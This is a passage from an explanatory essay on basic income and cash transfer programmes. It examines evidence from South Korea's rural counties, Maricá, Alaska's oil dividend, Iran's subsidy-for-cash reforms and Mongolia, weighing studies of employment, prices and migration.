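Some of the difference probably has other causes. More than half of the welfare households were single parents, compared with 16 percent of the Mincome households, and people may have looked down on single parents whatever programme they were on. The government had also presented Mincome as a scientific test, and 12 percent of those who gave a reason for joining said they wanted to help the research. A permanent programme couldn't offer that justification, though a payment that goes to everyone would hardly need one. Still, the difference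 is large enough that I would be surprised if it came entirely from the makeup of the groups.

### South Korea's rural counties

South Korea is paying a much larger share of residents than Canada did, for a different purpose. Many of its rural counties are losing people so quickly that officials speak of extinction. Since February 2026, residents of ten of these counties have each received 150,000 won (about $100) a month, whatever their age or income. The payments run until the end of 2027 and come as vouchers that people must spend locally.

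According to Asia Business Daily's *Rural Residents to Receive 150,000 Won Monthly as Seven Counties Selected*, 49 of the 69 counties with officially declining populations applied, and the agriculture ministry chose among them based on their risk of extinction and the quality of their plans, rather than at random. The ministry began with seven counties and soon raised the number to ten. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, reports that it has since added seven more.

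To qualify, people must have been registered in the county for at least 30 days before they apply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Here’s What Will Change from 2026*. They must also live there for at least three days, and the newspaper's *Seoul Office Workers Also Eligible for Basic Income* reports that this minimum is low enough to include people who work in the capital.

The first official figures look impressive. Financial News' *Population and Consumption Rise Through Rural Basic Income* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that by May the ten counties' population had risen by 4.7 percent and their number of local merchants by 13.2 percent. Yeoncheon County announced that residents had spent 83 percent of their first three months of payments. Asia Business Daily's *Yeoncheon County Sees Rural Basic Income Boost* (2026) reports that local-currency sales there were 333 percent higher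 in April than in the month before the launch, and 436 percent higher in the outlying townships.

The sales figures show very little, because sales paid for with vouchers have to rise when a county's residents receive and spend 13.6 billion won in vouchers. Some of those customers would have bought the same groceries with a bank card, so the important figure is the rise in total sales, including cash and cards. The growth in merchants is more interesting, but some of it may come from existing shops that registered to accept the vouchers. None of these figures covers prices, which are the main thing we could learn about from paying a whole county.

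### Where did the newcomers come from?

The rise in population began before anyone was paid. Asia Business Daily's *Households of Four to Receive 600,000 Won Monthly* reports that the population of the chosen counties rose noticeably after the government announced the plan. Cheongyang, which had been shrinking for seven years, had 29,482 people in November 2025. By April 2026 it was back above 30,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cheongyang County Population Recovers to 30,000 in Two Years*, in which a county official credited the programme with about 1,000 extra residents. Boeun, one of the seven later additions, was gaining 37 residents a day, according to SBS Star's *160,000 Won Monthly Basic Income*. At that rate, its population would grow by more than 3 percent in a month.

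The payments probably did attract people, since nothing else is likely to have caused such a sudden turn in so many places. Where those people came from is disputed. An official in Namhae, quoted in Yonhap News' *Awaiting a lifeline to overcome extinction crisis*, linked the increase there to expectations about the payments in adjacent cities. The government wants people to leave crowded cities, but if newcomers are instead leaving a neighbouring shrinking county that also applied and lost, the programme speeds up that county's decline. Some newcomers may hardly have moved. A student or commuter who already spent three days a week with her parents in the county has good reason to move her registration there.

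Records of where new residents were previously registered would settle much of this. The 39 counties that applied but were not among the first ten selected also wanted the programme, so they would make a useful comparison group, at least until seven of them joined. A fall in their populations after the announcement would suggest that they were losing people to the selected counties.

The government is considering a nationwide programme, but it can learn almost nothing about how one would work from the population gains, since people move to Cheongyang partly because other places don't pay. If every rural county paid 150,000 won, the payments would give nobody a reason to choose one county over another, though they might still draw people out of the cities. If the cities paid the same amount, the payments would no longer give people a reason to leave them.

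### Oil money in Maricá

The Brazilian city of Maricá, an hour from Rio de Janeiro, has run its programme for much longer. The city has about 200,000 residents and receives oil royalties. According to the Jain Family Institute's *Policy Implications of the Maricá Basic Income Evaluation* (2025), the city introduced its Citizens' Basic Income in 2015 and pays it in the mumbuca, a digital currency backed one-to-one by the Brazilian real but usable only in Maricá.

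Maricá's programme pays only families with a monthly income of up to three minimum wages, so it is not a universal basic income despite its name. About a quarter of residents were receiving it when researchers evaluated it. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which promotes basic income internationally, says in its *Note* that the programme does not meet the network's definition of a basic income. The payments are unusual because they have no end date, so people can plan around them.

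The Jain Family Institute, an American research organisation, worked with the Universidade Federal Fluminense to measure the effects. For *Welfare Effects of a Permanent Unconditional Cash Transfer Program* (2024), Balakrishnan, Costa and colleagues surveyed 5,182 people between September 2021 and April 2022, about half of them recipients. Recipients were not chosen by lottery, so the researchers used statistical matching. They estimated how likely each person was to be a recipient from their characteristics, and gave more weight to the non-recipients who most resembled recipients.

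Recipient households' income from work was 17 percent lower, but their total income, including the transfer, was 9 percent higher. The transfer averaged $180 a month in PPP dollars. Household consumption was about 5 percent higher, but consumption per person did not change significantly, which suggests that recipient households had more people.

If the payments caused all of that drop, people in Maricá reduced their earnings far more than recipients in the American trial, who earned about 5 percent less. A permanent payment could have a larger effect than one that ends after three years. But the programme accepts only low-income families, so recipients would earn less than other residents even if the money had no effect on work. Matching removes this bias only if the survey recorded everything that separates the two groups. It is hard to be confident that it did, so the randomized trials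 are a better guide to how people respond to cash.

A comparison between individuals also can't measure the programme's effect on the city as a whole. Smaniotto (2025), in *The effect of unconditional cash transfer programs on education*, uses the synthetic control method to compare Maricá with a weighted average of other municipalities that followed the same path before the payments. Maricá's score on Brazil's index of school quality then rose above that average. This comparison captures spillovers between families, but also the effects of anything else the city did with its oil money, including any extra spending on schools.

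### Does local currency keep money local?

Maricá and the Korean counties both want the payments to end up with local businesses. The hypothetical village with slack shows how much this could matter in principle. Its households spent 60 cents of each extra dollar on local services, and the donor's $10,000 raised output by $15,000. Now suppose that the donor pays in vouchers that only villagers accept, and that households spend them on top of everything they bought before. The first round of spending is then $10,000 instead of $6,000:

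$10,000 + $6,000 + $3,600 + … = $25,000

The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2.5. But households can easily get around the restriction. Each was already spending $600 a year on local services, so it can pay for $100 of those with vouchers and free up $100 in cash. It can then spend $60 on extra local services and $40 on goods from outside, as it would have done with a cash gift, which brings the multiplier back to 1.5. The Mexican food boxes also worked like cash to the extent that they contained food people would have bought anyway.

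A local currency therefore changes what people buy only when the payment is larger than their usual spending in the shops that accept it. This could well happen in rural Korea, where the vouchers are meant for neighbourhood shops and traditional markets. A family that used to drive to a supermarket in the next city may not have spent 600,000 won a month in such places. In that case the village shop gains sales that the supermarket loses, which helps the county but may not help the country as a whole.

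Even then, much of the money leaves the area quickly. A shopkeeper who sells a bag of rice for vouchers has to pay the wholesaler, and if the wholesaler is elsewhere, only the shop's margin becomes local income. The mumbuca could stay in Maricá for longer if shopkeepers spent it at other local businesses, but shopkeepers with suppliers outside the city need reais to pay them.

Vouchers may also make inflation worse. When GiveDirectly paid every adult in Khongoni, Malawi, people could spend their cash at shops in Lilongwe, which helped to keep prices down. Residents who must spend their payments locally can't do that, so shops with few competitors may be able to raise prices. In Mexico, the type of transfer affected shop prices most in places with little competition and poor access to other markets, which may also describe a remote Korean township. The lack of price data from the pilot is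 therefore a serious gap.

### Residence rules

Residency rules largely determine how many people a local payment attracts. A family of four that moved to a Korean county at the start of the programme could receive up to 14.4 million won (about $9,600) over two years. A 30-day wait for eligibility reduces that by about one month's payment. If the government had required a full year of residence first, as Alaska does for its dividend, the family would have lost half the money and had much less reason to move.

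GiveDirectly went further in its Kenyan basic income villages by excluding everyone who arrived after enrolment, and some villages still grew. But strict rules leave newcomers facing any rise in local rents and prices that the payments cause, without the money to offset it. This is a particular problem for a shrinking county, because newcomers are the people it most wants to keep.

In Dauphin, Forget studied only people who had lived there throughout 1974 to 1978. This kept anyone who moved to town for the guarantee out of her results, so they can't show whether the guarantee attracted people. The effect on rents would also depend on the place. A Korean county that has been losing residents for years probably has empty houses, so it can absorb several hundred families more easily than a growing city near Rio could.

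## Alaska's annual dividend

Alaska has sent nearly all of its residents a payment every year since 1982. Adults and children, rich and poor, receive the same amount, and unlike Mincome or the Korean vouchers, the programme has no end date. Researchers can therefore study a rich economy for effects that take decades to appear. But Alaska is a single case, and its payments began during an oil boom.

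### How oil revenue becomes a dividend

Oil companies pay Alaska royalties on what they extract. These royalties are a resource rent, meaning income from a scarce asset above the cost of producing it. A government can collect this rent and share it out. Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund.

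The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation manages the fund and describes its rules in *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. At least 25 percent of mineral royalties go into the fund's principal, or 50 percent for leases issued after 1979. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. Realized profits go into an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. In April 2026 the whole fund was worth $89.3 billion.

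The original plan for the fund did not include a dividend. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023) explains that Governor Hammond wanted residents to have a personal reason to protect the fund. After the first year, the state added up the fund's investment income over five years and divided about a tenth of the total equally among everyone who qualified. In 2016 the governor vetoed half of the payment, and since 2017 the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations, as the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) reports.

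| Year | Payment per person | |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | first dividend |
| 1984 | $331 | lowest before adjusting for inflation |
| 2000 | $1,964 | |
| 2008 | $3,269 | includes a $1,200 energy rebate |
| 2015 | $2,072 | last year before the veto |
| 2016 | $1,022 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | highest so far |
| 2024 | $1,702 | includes an energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | includes $200 of energy relief |

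Most of these figures come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the latest from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). According to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026), the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, so it bought less than the $331 dividend of 1984.

Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay indefinitely, the Peninsula Clarion reports. Refugees and permanent residents without citizenship qualify, but people who spent part of the previous year in prison for a felony do not. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people, or 84 percent of its population.

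The payments are small compared with most of those in the village experiments. The average household has received about $3,900 a year, and Jones and Marinescu put total dividends at about 7 percent of the state's labour income. Bibler and colleagues put them at 2 to 6 percent of all personal income in most years from 1994 to 2017. The 2018 payout of $1.02 billion was less than 2 percent of the state's $55 billion economy, and the 2025 payout was about $600 million.

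### Building a second Alaska

To estimate what would have happened without the dividend, Jones and Marinescu used the synthetic control method, as in the research on schools in Maricá. Here the comparison is with a mixture of other states that resembled Alaska before 1982:

effect = Alaska − (*w*₁ × state 1 + *w*₂ × state 2 + …)

The weights *w* cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In this made-up example, the numbers are the percentage of adults with a job.

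| | Year 1 | Year 2 | After payments begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 62 | 65 | 66 |
| State A | 60 | 62 | 63 |
| State B | 66 | 71 | 69 |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 62 | 65 | 65 |

The mixture matches Alaska exactly in the first two years, so the estimated effect is 66 − 65, or 1 point. But suppose State B's employment fell by 2 points only because a large factory closed there. Without the closure, the mixture would have been 65.7 and the estimated effect 0.3 points. Even after a good match in earlier years, later events that affect only some of the states can distort the estimate.

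Jones and Marinescu matched their substitute to Alaska on employment, industries, ages and education between 1977 and 1981. For employment, the substitute combines Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. To judge whether a gap between Alaska and the substitute could be chance, they repeated the exercise for every state and the District of Columbia, pretending that a dividend had begun in each of 36 years in turn, which gave 1,836 placebo estimates. The last column of the next table shows how closely the substitute followed Alaska before 1982, compared with the placebos.

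| Average difference, 1982–2014 | Estimate | 95% range | Match before 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a job | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 | better than 68% of placebos |
| Adults working part-time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 | better than 75% |
| Adults working or looking for work | +1.2 points | −1.9 to +4.2 | worse than 90% |
| Weekly hours of people with jobs | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 | worse than 75% |

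Alaska's dividend produced no detectable change in employment, but part-time work rose by 17 percent. The increase was largest among married women, at 3.5 percentage points, and too small among men to distinguish from chance. Some of the new part-time workers may have cut back from full-time jobs and others may have had no job before, but the data do not separate the two groups.

The part-time result is less secure than it looks in the table. When Jones and Marinescu used one common mixture of states for both main outcomes, the part-time increase shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, and employment rose by 3.2 points. The part-time estimate also moved closer to zero when they matched on oil production and when they compared Alaska with Washington State alone. The 1,836 placebos are not independent, because a fake dividend in Ohio in 1990 and another in 1991 use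 nearly the same data. With only the 51 placebos that start in 1982, the range for employment doubles to about 6 points either way, and the part-time effect narrowly misses the usual significance threshold.

### Did local spending replace the lost work?

Jones and Marinescu expected the income effect to reduce employment. They found no reduction, so they infer that recipients' spending created enough jobs to offset the income effect. They support this with a two-part calculation.

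The first part predicts the income effect. A study of Swedish lottery winners found that a prize of $140,000 lowers employment by 2 percentage points. A household that receives $3,962 a year for 79 years, the average Alaskan lifespan, has the equivalent of $119,309 today at an interest rate of 3 percent. The predicted effect is therefore

−2 × 119,309 / 140,000 = −1.7 points

The second part predicts the jobs that the spending creates. Jones and Marinescu assume that people spend half of the dividend and that 69 percent of this spending stays in Alaska. Earlier research on American states suggests that $100,000 of government spending creates 1.9 jobs. With an average dividend of $1,495 per person, this gives

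0.69 × 0.5 × 1.9 × 1,495 / 100,000 = 0.0098, or +1.0 point

A second method, based on how stock market gains affect local employment, gives the same result. Together, the two parts predict a fall of 0.7 points, close to the measured rise of 0.1 points.

The calculation shows that an offset is plausible, but the Alaskan data barely test it. The range for employment is −3.0 to +3.3 points, which includes the −1.7 expected if the spending had created no jobs. Nearly all the evidence for the offset comes from the lottery and spending studies.

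The result also depends on the inputs. The assumption that people spend half of the dividend is a guess. Jones and Marinescu took an estimate of 25 cents per dollar for everyday purchases from the economist Lorenz Kueng's work and doubled it to allow for durable goods. The demand effect rises to between 1.3 and 1.6 points if recipients spend 65 to 81 cents per dollar, as in OpenResearch's American trial, and falls to 0.5 points if they spend only 25 cents. The income effect may also be too large, since it assumes 79 years of future dividends, more than most workers have left. For a 40-year-old with 39 years left, the same method predicts a fall of about 1.3 points. A study with a margin of 3 points couldn't distinguish any of these combinations from zero.

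Jones and Marinescu also looked for the demand effect by industry. Extra local spending should support jobs in shops and restaurants more than jobs in industries that produce tradable goods, whose customers are mostly elsewhere. They found that employment fell by 4.8 points in tradable industries and hardly changed (+0.2) in non-tradable ones. That fits the theory, but the substitutes matched Alaska poorly even before the dividend existed, when the typical gap was 6.0 points for tradable jobs and 4.4 for non-tradable jobs. The later gap of 4.8 points is therefore very weak evidence that the dividend had an effect.

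A simpler explanation is that the dividend is too small to change whether people work. Jones and Marinescu reply that over a lifetime it is worth more than most of the Swedish lottery prizes, and that the effect of those prizes grew in proportion to their size. This is reasonable, but people may not think of a cheque each October as a lump sum of $119,000.

### What else happened around 1982

Workers finished the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977, the first year in the comparison. Three years later, new oil revenue allowed the state to repeal its income tax, which had rates from 3 to 14.5 percent. Bibler and colleagues consider these changes a reason to be cautious about any long-run estimate. The five years used for matching were probably among the least typical in Alaska's history.

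Jones and Marinescu checked for several of these problems. When they tested the tax repeal instead of the dividend, they found no effect on employment or part-time work, though they could follow it for only about two years before the dividend began. Migration to Alaska rose just before 1982, but adjusting for it made little difference. When they also matched on oil production as a share of the economy, the employment estimate became more positive. They took this to suggest that oil had, if anything, hidden a gain in jobs, because another study found that oil's cumulative effect on Alaskans' real income turned negative after 1985.

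These checks help, but they don't fully separate the dividend's effects from those of oil. Jones and Marinescu point out that the dividend doesn't closely follow yearly oil prices, because the fund invests around the world. New oil revenue fell from 12.2 percent of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6 percent by 2016. This is a good defence of studies that compare large dividends with small ones, but it helps less with studies that compare Alaska before and after 1982. Alaska could pay a dividend only because it had oil, and oil also paid for roads, schools and government jobs. There is no state with the same oil revenue and no dividend, which would be the ideal comparison.

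Residents paid no tax to fund the dividend, but the state could have spent the money on other things. Jones and Marinescu estimate that the dividend may have reduced the share of Alaska's budget spent on education and somewhat increased the share spent on highways, with no clear change in welfare spending. For these figures too, Alaska and its comparison group matched poorly before 1982.

### The months after the payment

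Bibler and colleagues avoid the upheavals around 1982 by comparing how work changes each autumn across years. Most residents receive the dividend in the first week of October, and the amount varies from year to year. If average hours fell by two a week between August and November when the dividend was $1,000, and by three when it was $2,000, the extra hour would be the estimated effect of another $1,000, because both declines include the normal autumn slowdown. Other states would be a poor comparison because Alaskan employment is about 15 percent higher in July and August than in January, while the difference in the average state is less than 5 percent.

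The data come from interviews from 1994 to 2017 with people aged 20 to 55. An extra $1,000 per person raised men's employment by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 87 percent, but the rise faded by January. Women's employment did not change, but employed women worked 1.3 fewer hours a week until February. Women with children under six cut back by more than two hours a week. For men and women together, weekly hours fell by 0.57 from an average of 30, or 1.9 percent. The drop lasted about five months, so it amounts to 0.8 percent over a year.

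Bibler and colleagues describe the rise in men's employment as the most direct evidence so far that universal cash creates demand for workers. If the dividend affected only people's willingness to work, men's employment should have fallen or stayed the same. The rise could have other explanations, including one the researchers mention, that the money may help some men pay the costs of getting to a job.

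The study covers about 168,000 interviews but only about two dozen dividends. Everyone interviewed in the same year faced the same payment, so the published margins of error, which treat each household as separate, are probably too narrow. Timing is also a concern because the fund pays large dividends after several good years in the markets, which is when recessions tend to start. In 2008, a large payment arrived during the financial crisis. *Control VAR* (2025), a paper on statistical methods, points out that models using only Alaskan data attribute national downturns to the dividends that preceded them.

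Bibler and colleagues partly address this objection with placebo tests, which ran the same analysis on every other state, where Alaska's dividend should have no effect. No other state had as large a fall in women's hours or as large a rise in men's employment. When they added comparison states to the main analysis, both effects remained but shrank by about a third, to a fall of 0.8 hours for women and a rise of 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points for men.

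### Why the studies of work can disagree

Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn (2018) reached a less favourable conclusion from yearly data. They found that when income from sources other than work rises by 10 percent, Alaskans work about 1 percent less, with slightly larger effects for married women in some versions of their analysis. Earlier studies of lotteries and guaranteed incomes found similar effects.

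Feinberg and Kuehn compared households within Alaska, where a family of five receives more than a couple. But every business in Anchorage gains customers in October, whether or not its workers have children. The effect of everyone's spending is therefore the same for both households and cancels out of the comparison, just as the term *cS* cancelled when comparing two areas of one country. Their estimate includes only the income effect, while Jones and Marinescu's also includes the demand effect, so the first can be negative even if the second is zero.

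Their estimate also has problems, which Bibler and colleagues describe. Once the analysis allows for differences between years, the remaining variation comes from family size, and large families work different hours for many reasons besides the dividend. The survey also does not record who received the dividend or how much, and its questions about hours don't match the payment dates.

The autumn study compares August with November, so it misses any effect of the dividend that lasts all year. Residents know that the dividend is coming, and a nurse who works four days a week all year because of it works four days in both months. Jones and Marinescu's method could detect that change. Conversely, a 1.7-point rise in men's employment for three months averages about 0.4 points over a year, which is far too small for a yearly study with a margin of 3 points to detect.

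The three results are therefore compatible, but they don't confirm each other. The safest conclusion is that a dividend of this size has not caused a large fall in employment in Alaska. Some people, particularly mothers of young children, probably work a little less because of it.

### Spending and prices

Economists disagree about how much of the dividend people spend when it arrives. According to Lerner (2019), in *The Impacts of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, Chang-Tai Hsieh (2003) found that Alaskan households spread their spending evenly over the year, even though the same households adjusted their spending in response to tax refunds. Kueng (2018) found that everyday purchases jump by about 25 cents per dollar of dividend, the estimate that Jones and Marinescu used. Such a jump would help explain why men's employment rises in the last months of the year. Alaskan shops and airlines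 also advertise dividend sales at that time.

The evidence on consumer prices is very thin. Jones and Marinescu left them for future research. Advertised autumn sales are weak evidence that some sellers cut prices to compete for dividend money, but sellers do not advertise price increases. The advertisements also do not show whether rents are higher all year because tenants can count on the dividend.

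Any permanent effect of the dividend on prices would be hard to detect. In the hypothetical village with fixed output, a gift worth 2 percent of income would raise the price of local services by 5 percent. That is an extreme case, since Alaska can bring in goods and seasonal workers. Even a rise of that size, spread over the years when the programme began, would be difficult to separate from the effects of the oil boom. The failure to find dividend inflation in Alaska is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. The village experiments provide much better evidence because their price surveys were designed to measure such effects.

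### Poverty, inequality and crime

The dividend matters most to people with little other income. Matthew Berman (2018) estimated its effect on poverty among Alaska Native people by subtracting the payment from their incomes and counting who fell below the poverty line. Lerner reports that in some periods, their poverty rate was as much as 10 percentage points lower with the dividend. If some people would work more without the dividend, the true effect is smaller. The effect must also have shrunk in recent years, because a $1,000 dividend lifts fewer families over the line than a $2,000 one did.

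The dividend's long-term effect on inequality is also hard to measure. An equal payment narrows the gap between incomes in percentage terms, since $1,000 adds 5 percent to an income of $20,000 and half a percent to an income of $200,000. But oil also changed who earned what, so to tell whether four decades of dividends have lowered inequality in Alaska, researchers would again need a similar state with oil but no dividend.

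Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer (2020) found that substance-abuse incidents rose in the weeks after the payment, while property crime fell. Bibler and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, suggest that spreading the payments over the year might reduce the crime that follows a single large one. Comparing October with other months can show changes in the timing of crime, but not whether the dividend changes the amount of crime in a typical year.

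### Schools or a bigger cheque

Many Alaskans value the dividend highly. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40 percent said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and only 20 percent said it had made none. Fifty-five percent reported no effect on work, 21 percent a positive effect and 16 percent a negative one. In *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*, Bohrer (2025) describes a single mother in Fairbanks whose family spent $2,600 of its $3,000 on heating fuel. Some people in rural villages use the money for snowmachines, which they need for hunting and trapping.

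Hammond thought residents who received dividends would defend the fund. But the constitution protects only the principal. The dividend depends on ordinary law and a yearly budget, and since 2018 the legislature has also used the fund's earnings to pay for government. The law caps the yearly withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. This withdrawal now provides more than 66 percent of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, so money paid out as dividends isn't available for other state spending.

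The withdrawal was $3.8 billion for the fiscal year that included the 2025 dividend. Paying about 600,000 people $1,000 each took roughly 16 percent of it. Bohrer reports that the old formula would have paid each person about $3,800. That would have taken about 60 percent of the withdrawal. Lawmakers said $1,000 was what they could afford while raising school funding and limiting how much they took from savings.

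Legislators had much the same argument in 2026. In April the state House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend and nearly $158 million in one-time money for schools (Smith 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). A $1,500 dividend would have cost about $300 million more than a $1,000 one, a difference almost twice as large as the school money. Negotiators settled on $1,000 plus the $200 of energy relief. The war between the United States and Iran had raised oil prices, and the $200 was meant to share the extra revenue, KSTK (2026) reports. In September the state announced that schools would get $115 million of that revenue (Smith 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

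This way of setting the amount makes the dividend less useful for research. Under the formula, its size depended mostly on world financial markets. Now it can rise because oil prices are high or fall because the state is short of money, and either condition can also affect Alaskan jobs directly. A study like the autumn one would be harder to trust if it used data from the 2020s.

Defenders of a larger dividend argue that cutting it to fund government hits poorer families hardest. Keithley, in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, makes this argument about middle- and lower-income households, which have little investment income. Paying $1,000 instead of $3,800 costs a family of four $11,200, which is 19 percent of an income of $60,000 but less than 4 percent of an income of $300,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would take more from the richer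 family. But poorer families rely more on public schools and state services, so the overall effect on them also depends on how the state spends the money it keeps.

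## National and tribal payments from oil, mining, casinos and public funds

Alaska's dividend has shrunk mainly because legislators chose to spend the money on other things. Iran's national payment lost most of its value without a vote to cut it, because the government fixed the amount in rials while the currency was rapidly losing value. In its first years, the Iranian scheme paid more than 70 million people, over a hundred times as many as Alaska's.

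### Iran swaps cheap fuel for cash

For decades Iran sold fuel to its people far below the export price. On 18 December 2010 the government raised the price of rationed petrol from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre and increased many other energy prices even more steeply. In return it paid nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $44. It had deposited the first payments in household accounts in advance but kept them frozen until the day prices went up.

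*Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) puts Iran's payment at 28 percent of median household income per person. Paying 73 million people cost about 400 trillion rials a year, or roughly 6 to 7 percent of GDP. Alaska's 2018 payout was less than 2 percent of its GDP.

By law, households were to get half of the revenue from the higher prices, businesses 30 percent and the government 20 percent. But the payments to households alone exceeded the new revenue, and the government covered part of the gap with money from the central bank.

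The payment was compensation, so a family's real gain was smaller than the cash:

net gain = payment − extra cost of energy

A family with two cars could lose from this exchange, while a poor family that used little fuel gained much more than it lost. If the higher prices had paid for the whole scheme and households had borne all of the increase, the average gain would have been zero.

### Did Iranians work less?

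Critics in Iran said that the money was making poor people idle. This is hard to test, because almost everyone began receiving the same amount at about the same time. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei therefore compared households by how much the money mattered to them:

intensity = payment / household income in the year before the payments

A family of four received 21.8 million rials a year. For a family with an earlier income of 50 million rials, that equals 44 percent of income, compared with 11 percent for a family with 200 million. If cash discourages work, hours should fall more in the poorer family. The researchers followed the same households over time, so lasting differences between them, such as education, should not distort the result. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Labor Supply*, an earlier version by Salehi-Isfahani, also used the fact that some households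 joined late and that interviewers visited in different months, after different numbers of payments.

Neither version reports a negative effect on work. The abstract quoted in Phenomenal World's *COMPENSATION TREATMENT* reports no fall in hours or in the share of people working or looking for work. Women and self-employed men worked more. These results fit the evidence from other low- and middle-income countries.

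However, this method could hide a fall in work caused by the cash. Some households had a low income in the year before the payments because of bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job. They would count as intensively treated, and many would have worked more the following year anyway as they recovered. The comparison also leaves out any change in wages or demand that affected rich and poor households equally.

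The result is therefore decent evidence that the poor did not give up work in large numbers, but weaker evidence about a basic income paid for by taxes. In a summary for the IGC, a research centre on growth in poorer countries, the researchers say the programme came very close to a universal basic income, but stress that its funding was different. Higher energy prices don't reduce the reward for an extra hour of work as directly as an income tax does.

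### Four causes of Iranian inflation

Inflation was about 10 percent when the payments began. According to Iran's central bank, it averaged 21.5 percent in the Iranian year that started in March 2011, 30.5 percent in the next and 34.7 percent in the one after that. Together these raised prices by a factor of

1.215 × 1.305 × 1.347 = 2.14

The payment stayed at 455,000 rials, so by the third year it bought less than half of what it had at first.

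More expensive energy accounts for some of the early rise in Iran's inflation. If households spend 4 percent of their budgets on fuel and its price quadruples, the cost of living goes up by 12 percent, plus whatever businesses add to their prices to cover their fuel bills. Unless fuel prices rise again, this increase drops out of the inflation rate after a year or two, but Iran's inflation kept climbing.

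Household demand is the cause that matters most for a basic income, and it probably rose less than the size of the payments suggests. If a government pays out 100 and collects 70 through higher fuel prices, households as a whole have only 30 more to spend. Demand might rise a little further because poor families spend a larger share of their money than rich ones, but most of the 100 moves from heavy fuel users to light ones.

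The remaining 30 is a deficit, which is more inflationary if the central bank creates money to cover it. Iran's central bank was also lending heavily for a public housing scheme at the time, so the cash payments were only one reason the money supply grew.

In 2012, sanctions by the United States and the European Union sharply reduced Iran's oil sales and its access to foreign banks. The market price of a dollar roughly tripled between late 2011 and October 2012, which made imports much more expensive. By reducing the government's oil revenue, sanctions also widened its deficit, so the inflation cannot be divided neatly between the two causes.

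Inflation had fallen to about 9 percent by 2016–17, even though the government was still paying tens of millions of people every month. It rose above 30 percent after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, by which time the payment was too small to matter much. If the payments had been the main cause of inflation, it should have been highest when they were worth most. They may well have added to price rises in 2011, but the sustained inflation probably came from money creation and the collapse of the currency. This judgement rests on timing, because the whole country was paid and there is no unpaid region for comparison.

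As inflation shrank the payment's real value, it also brought back the fuel subsidy that the payment had replaced. The government had fixed fuel prices in rials too, and it didn't raise petrol prices again until 2014. As other prices doubled, fuel became cheap again in real terms.

### The 2026 food credit

Iran has repeated this exchange of subsidies for cash several times. It raised petrol prices in November 2019 and promised payments to about 60 million people. In 2022 it removed a subsidy on food imports and paid most people 3 or 4 million rials a month.

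The latest round began in January 2026, after a week of protests over the economy. Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests* (2026) reports that the government announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials (about $7) for every citizen for four months. At that exchange rate, the original 455,000 rials would be worth 32 cents.

Iran's government had sold importers dollars at a special low price. According to Annahar's *Iran announces $7 monthly payment amid protests over economic crisis*, the government said it would redirect the $10 billion a year it spent on such subsidies to 80 million people. The $7 monthly credit would buy about 100 eggs or a kilogram of red meat. Recipients get an electronic voucher that more than 268,000 shops accept, with the first four months paid at once, according to NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates*. Unused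 credit carries over to later months.

The value of the credit began falling immediately. bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026) reports that 10 million rials were worth $6.25 by early February, and that food prices rose steeply after the special exchange rates ended. As in 2010, the reform that funded the payment also raised prices.

But most of the inflation has other causes, since the credit is worth about $7 and prices were already rising before the government announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that the rial lost 60 percent of its value in the months after Iran's twelve-day war in 2025, and that food inflation had reached 64 percent by October, before the announcement. It was 105 percent by February, shortly before another war started.

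In October, during an American blockade, the Iranian government was preparing a larger food voucher (Republika, *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar*, 2026). The voucher may no longer be close to universal. Miller (2026), in *Iran Regime's Food Voucher Scheme Excludes Millions*, writes that it leaves out millions of people and buys less and less, though the outlet is openly hostile to the government.

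### Mongolia's election promises

Mongolia tried to share out its copper, coal and gold revenue, and politicians set the size of the payments before they knew what the mines would earn. *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) traces the idea to the 2004 election, when the Democratic Party did unexpectedly well after promising money for every child. The government began paying poor families with several children in 2005 and extended the payment to all children in 2006, as copper prices climbed.

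In 2008 Mongolia's Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks, about $855. Its main rival first called this unaffordable, then promised 1.5 million. Paying that to everyone would have cost 65 percent of GDP, and neither party said where the money would come from. Copper prices crashed a few months after the election. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent the country $187 million on the condition that it drop untargeted payments.

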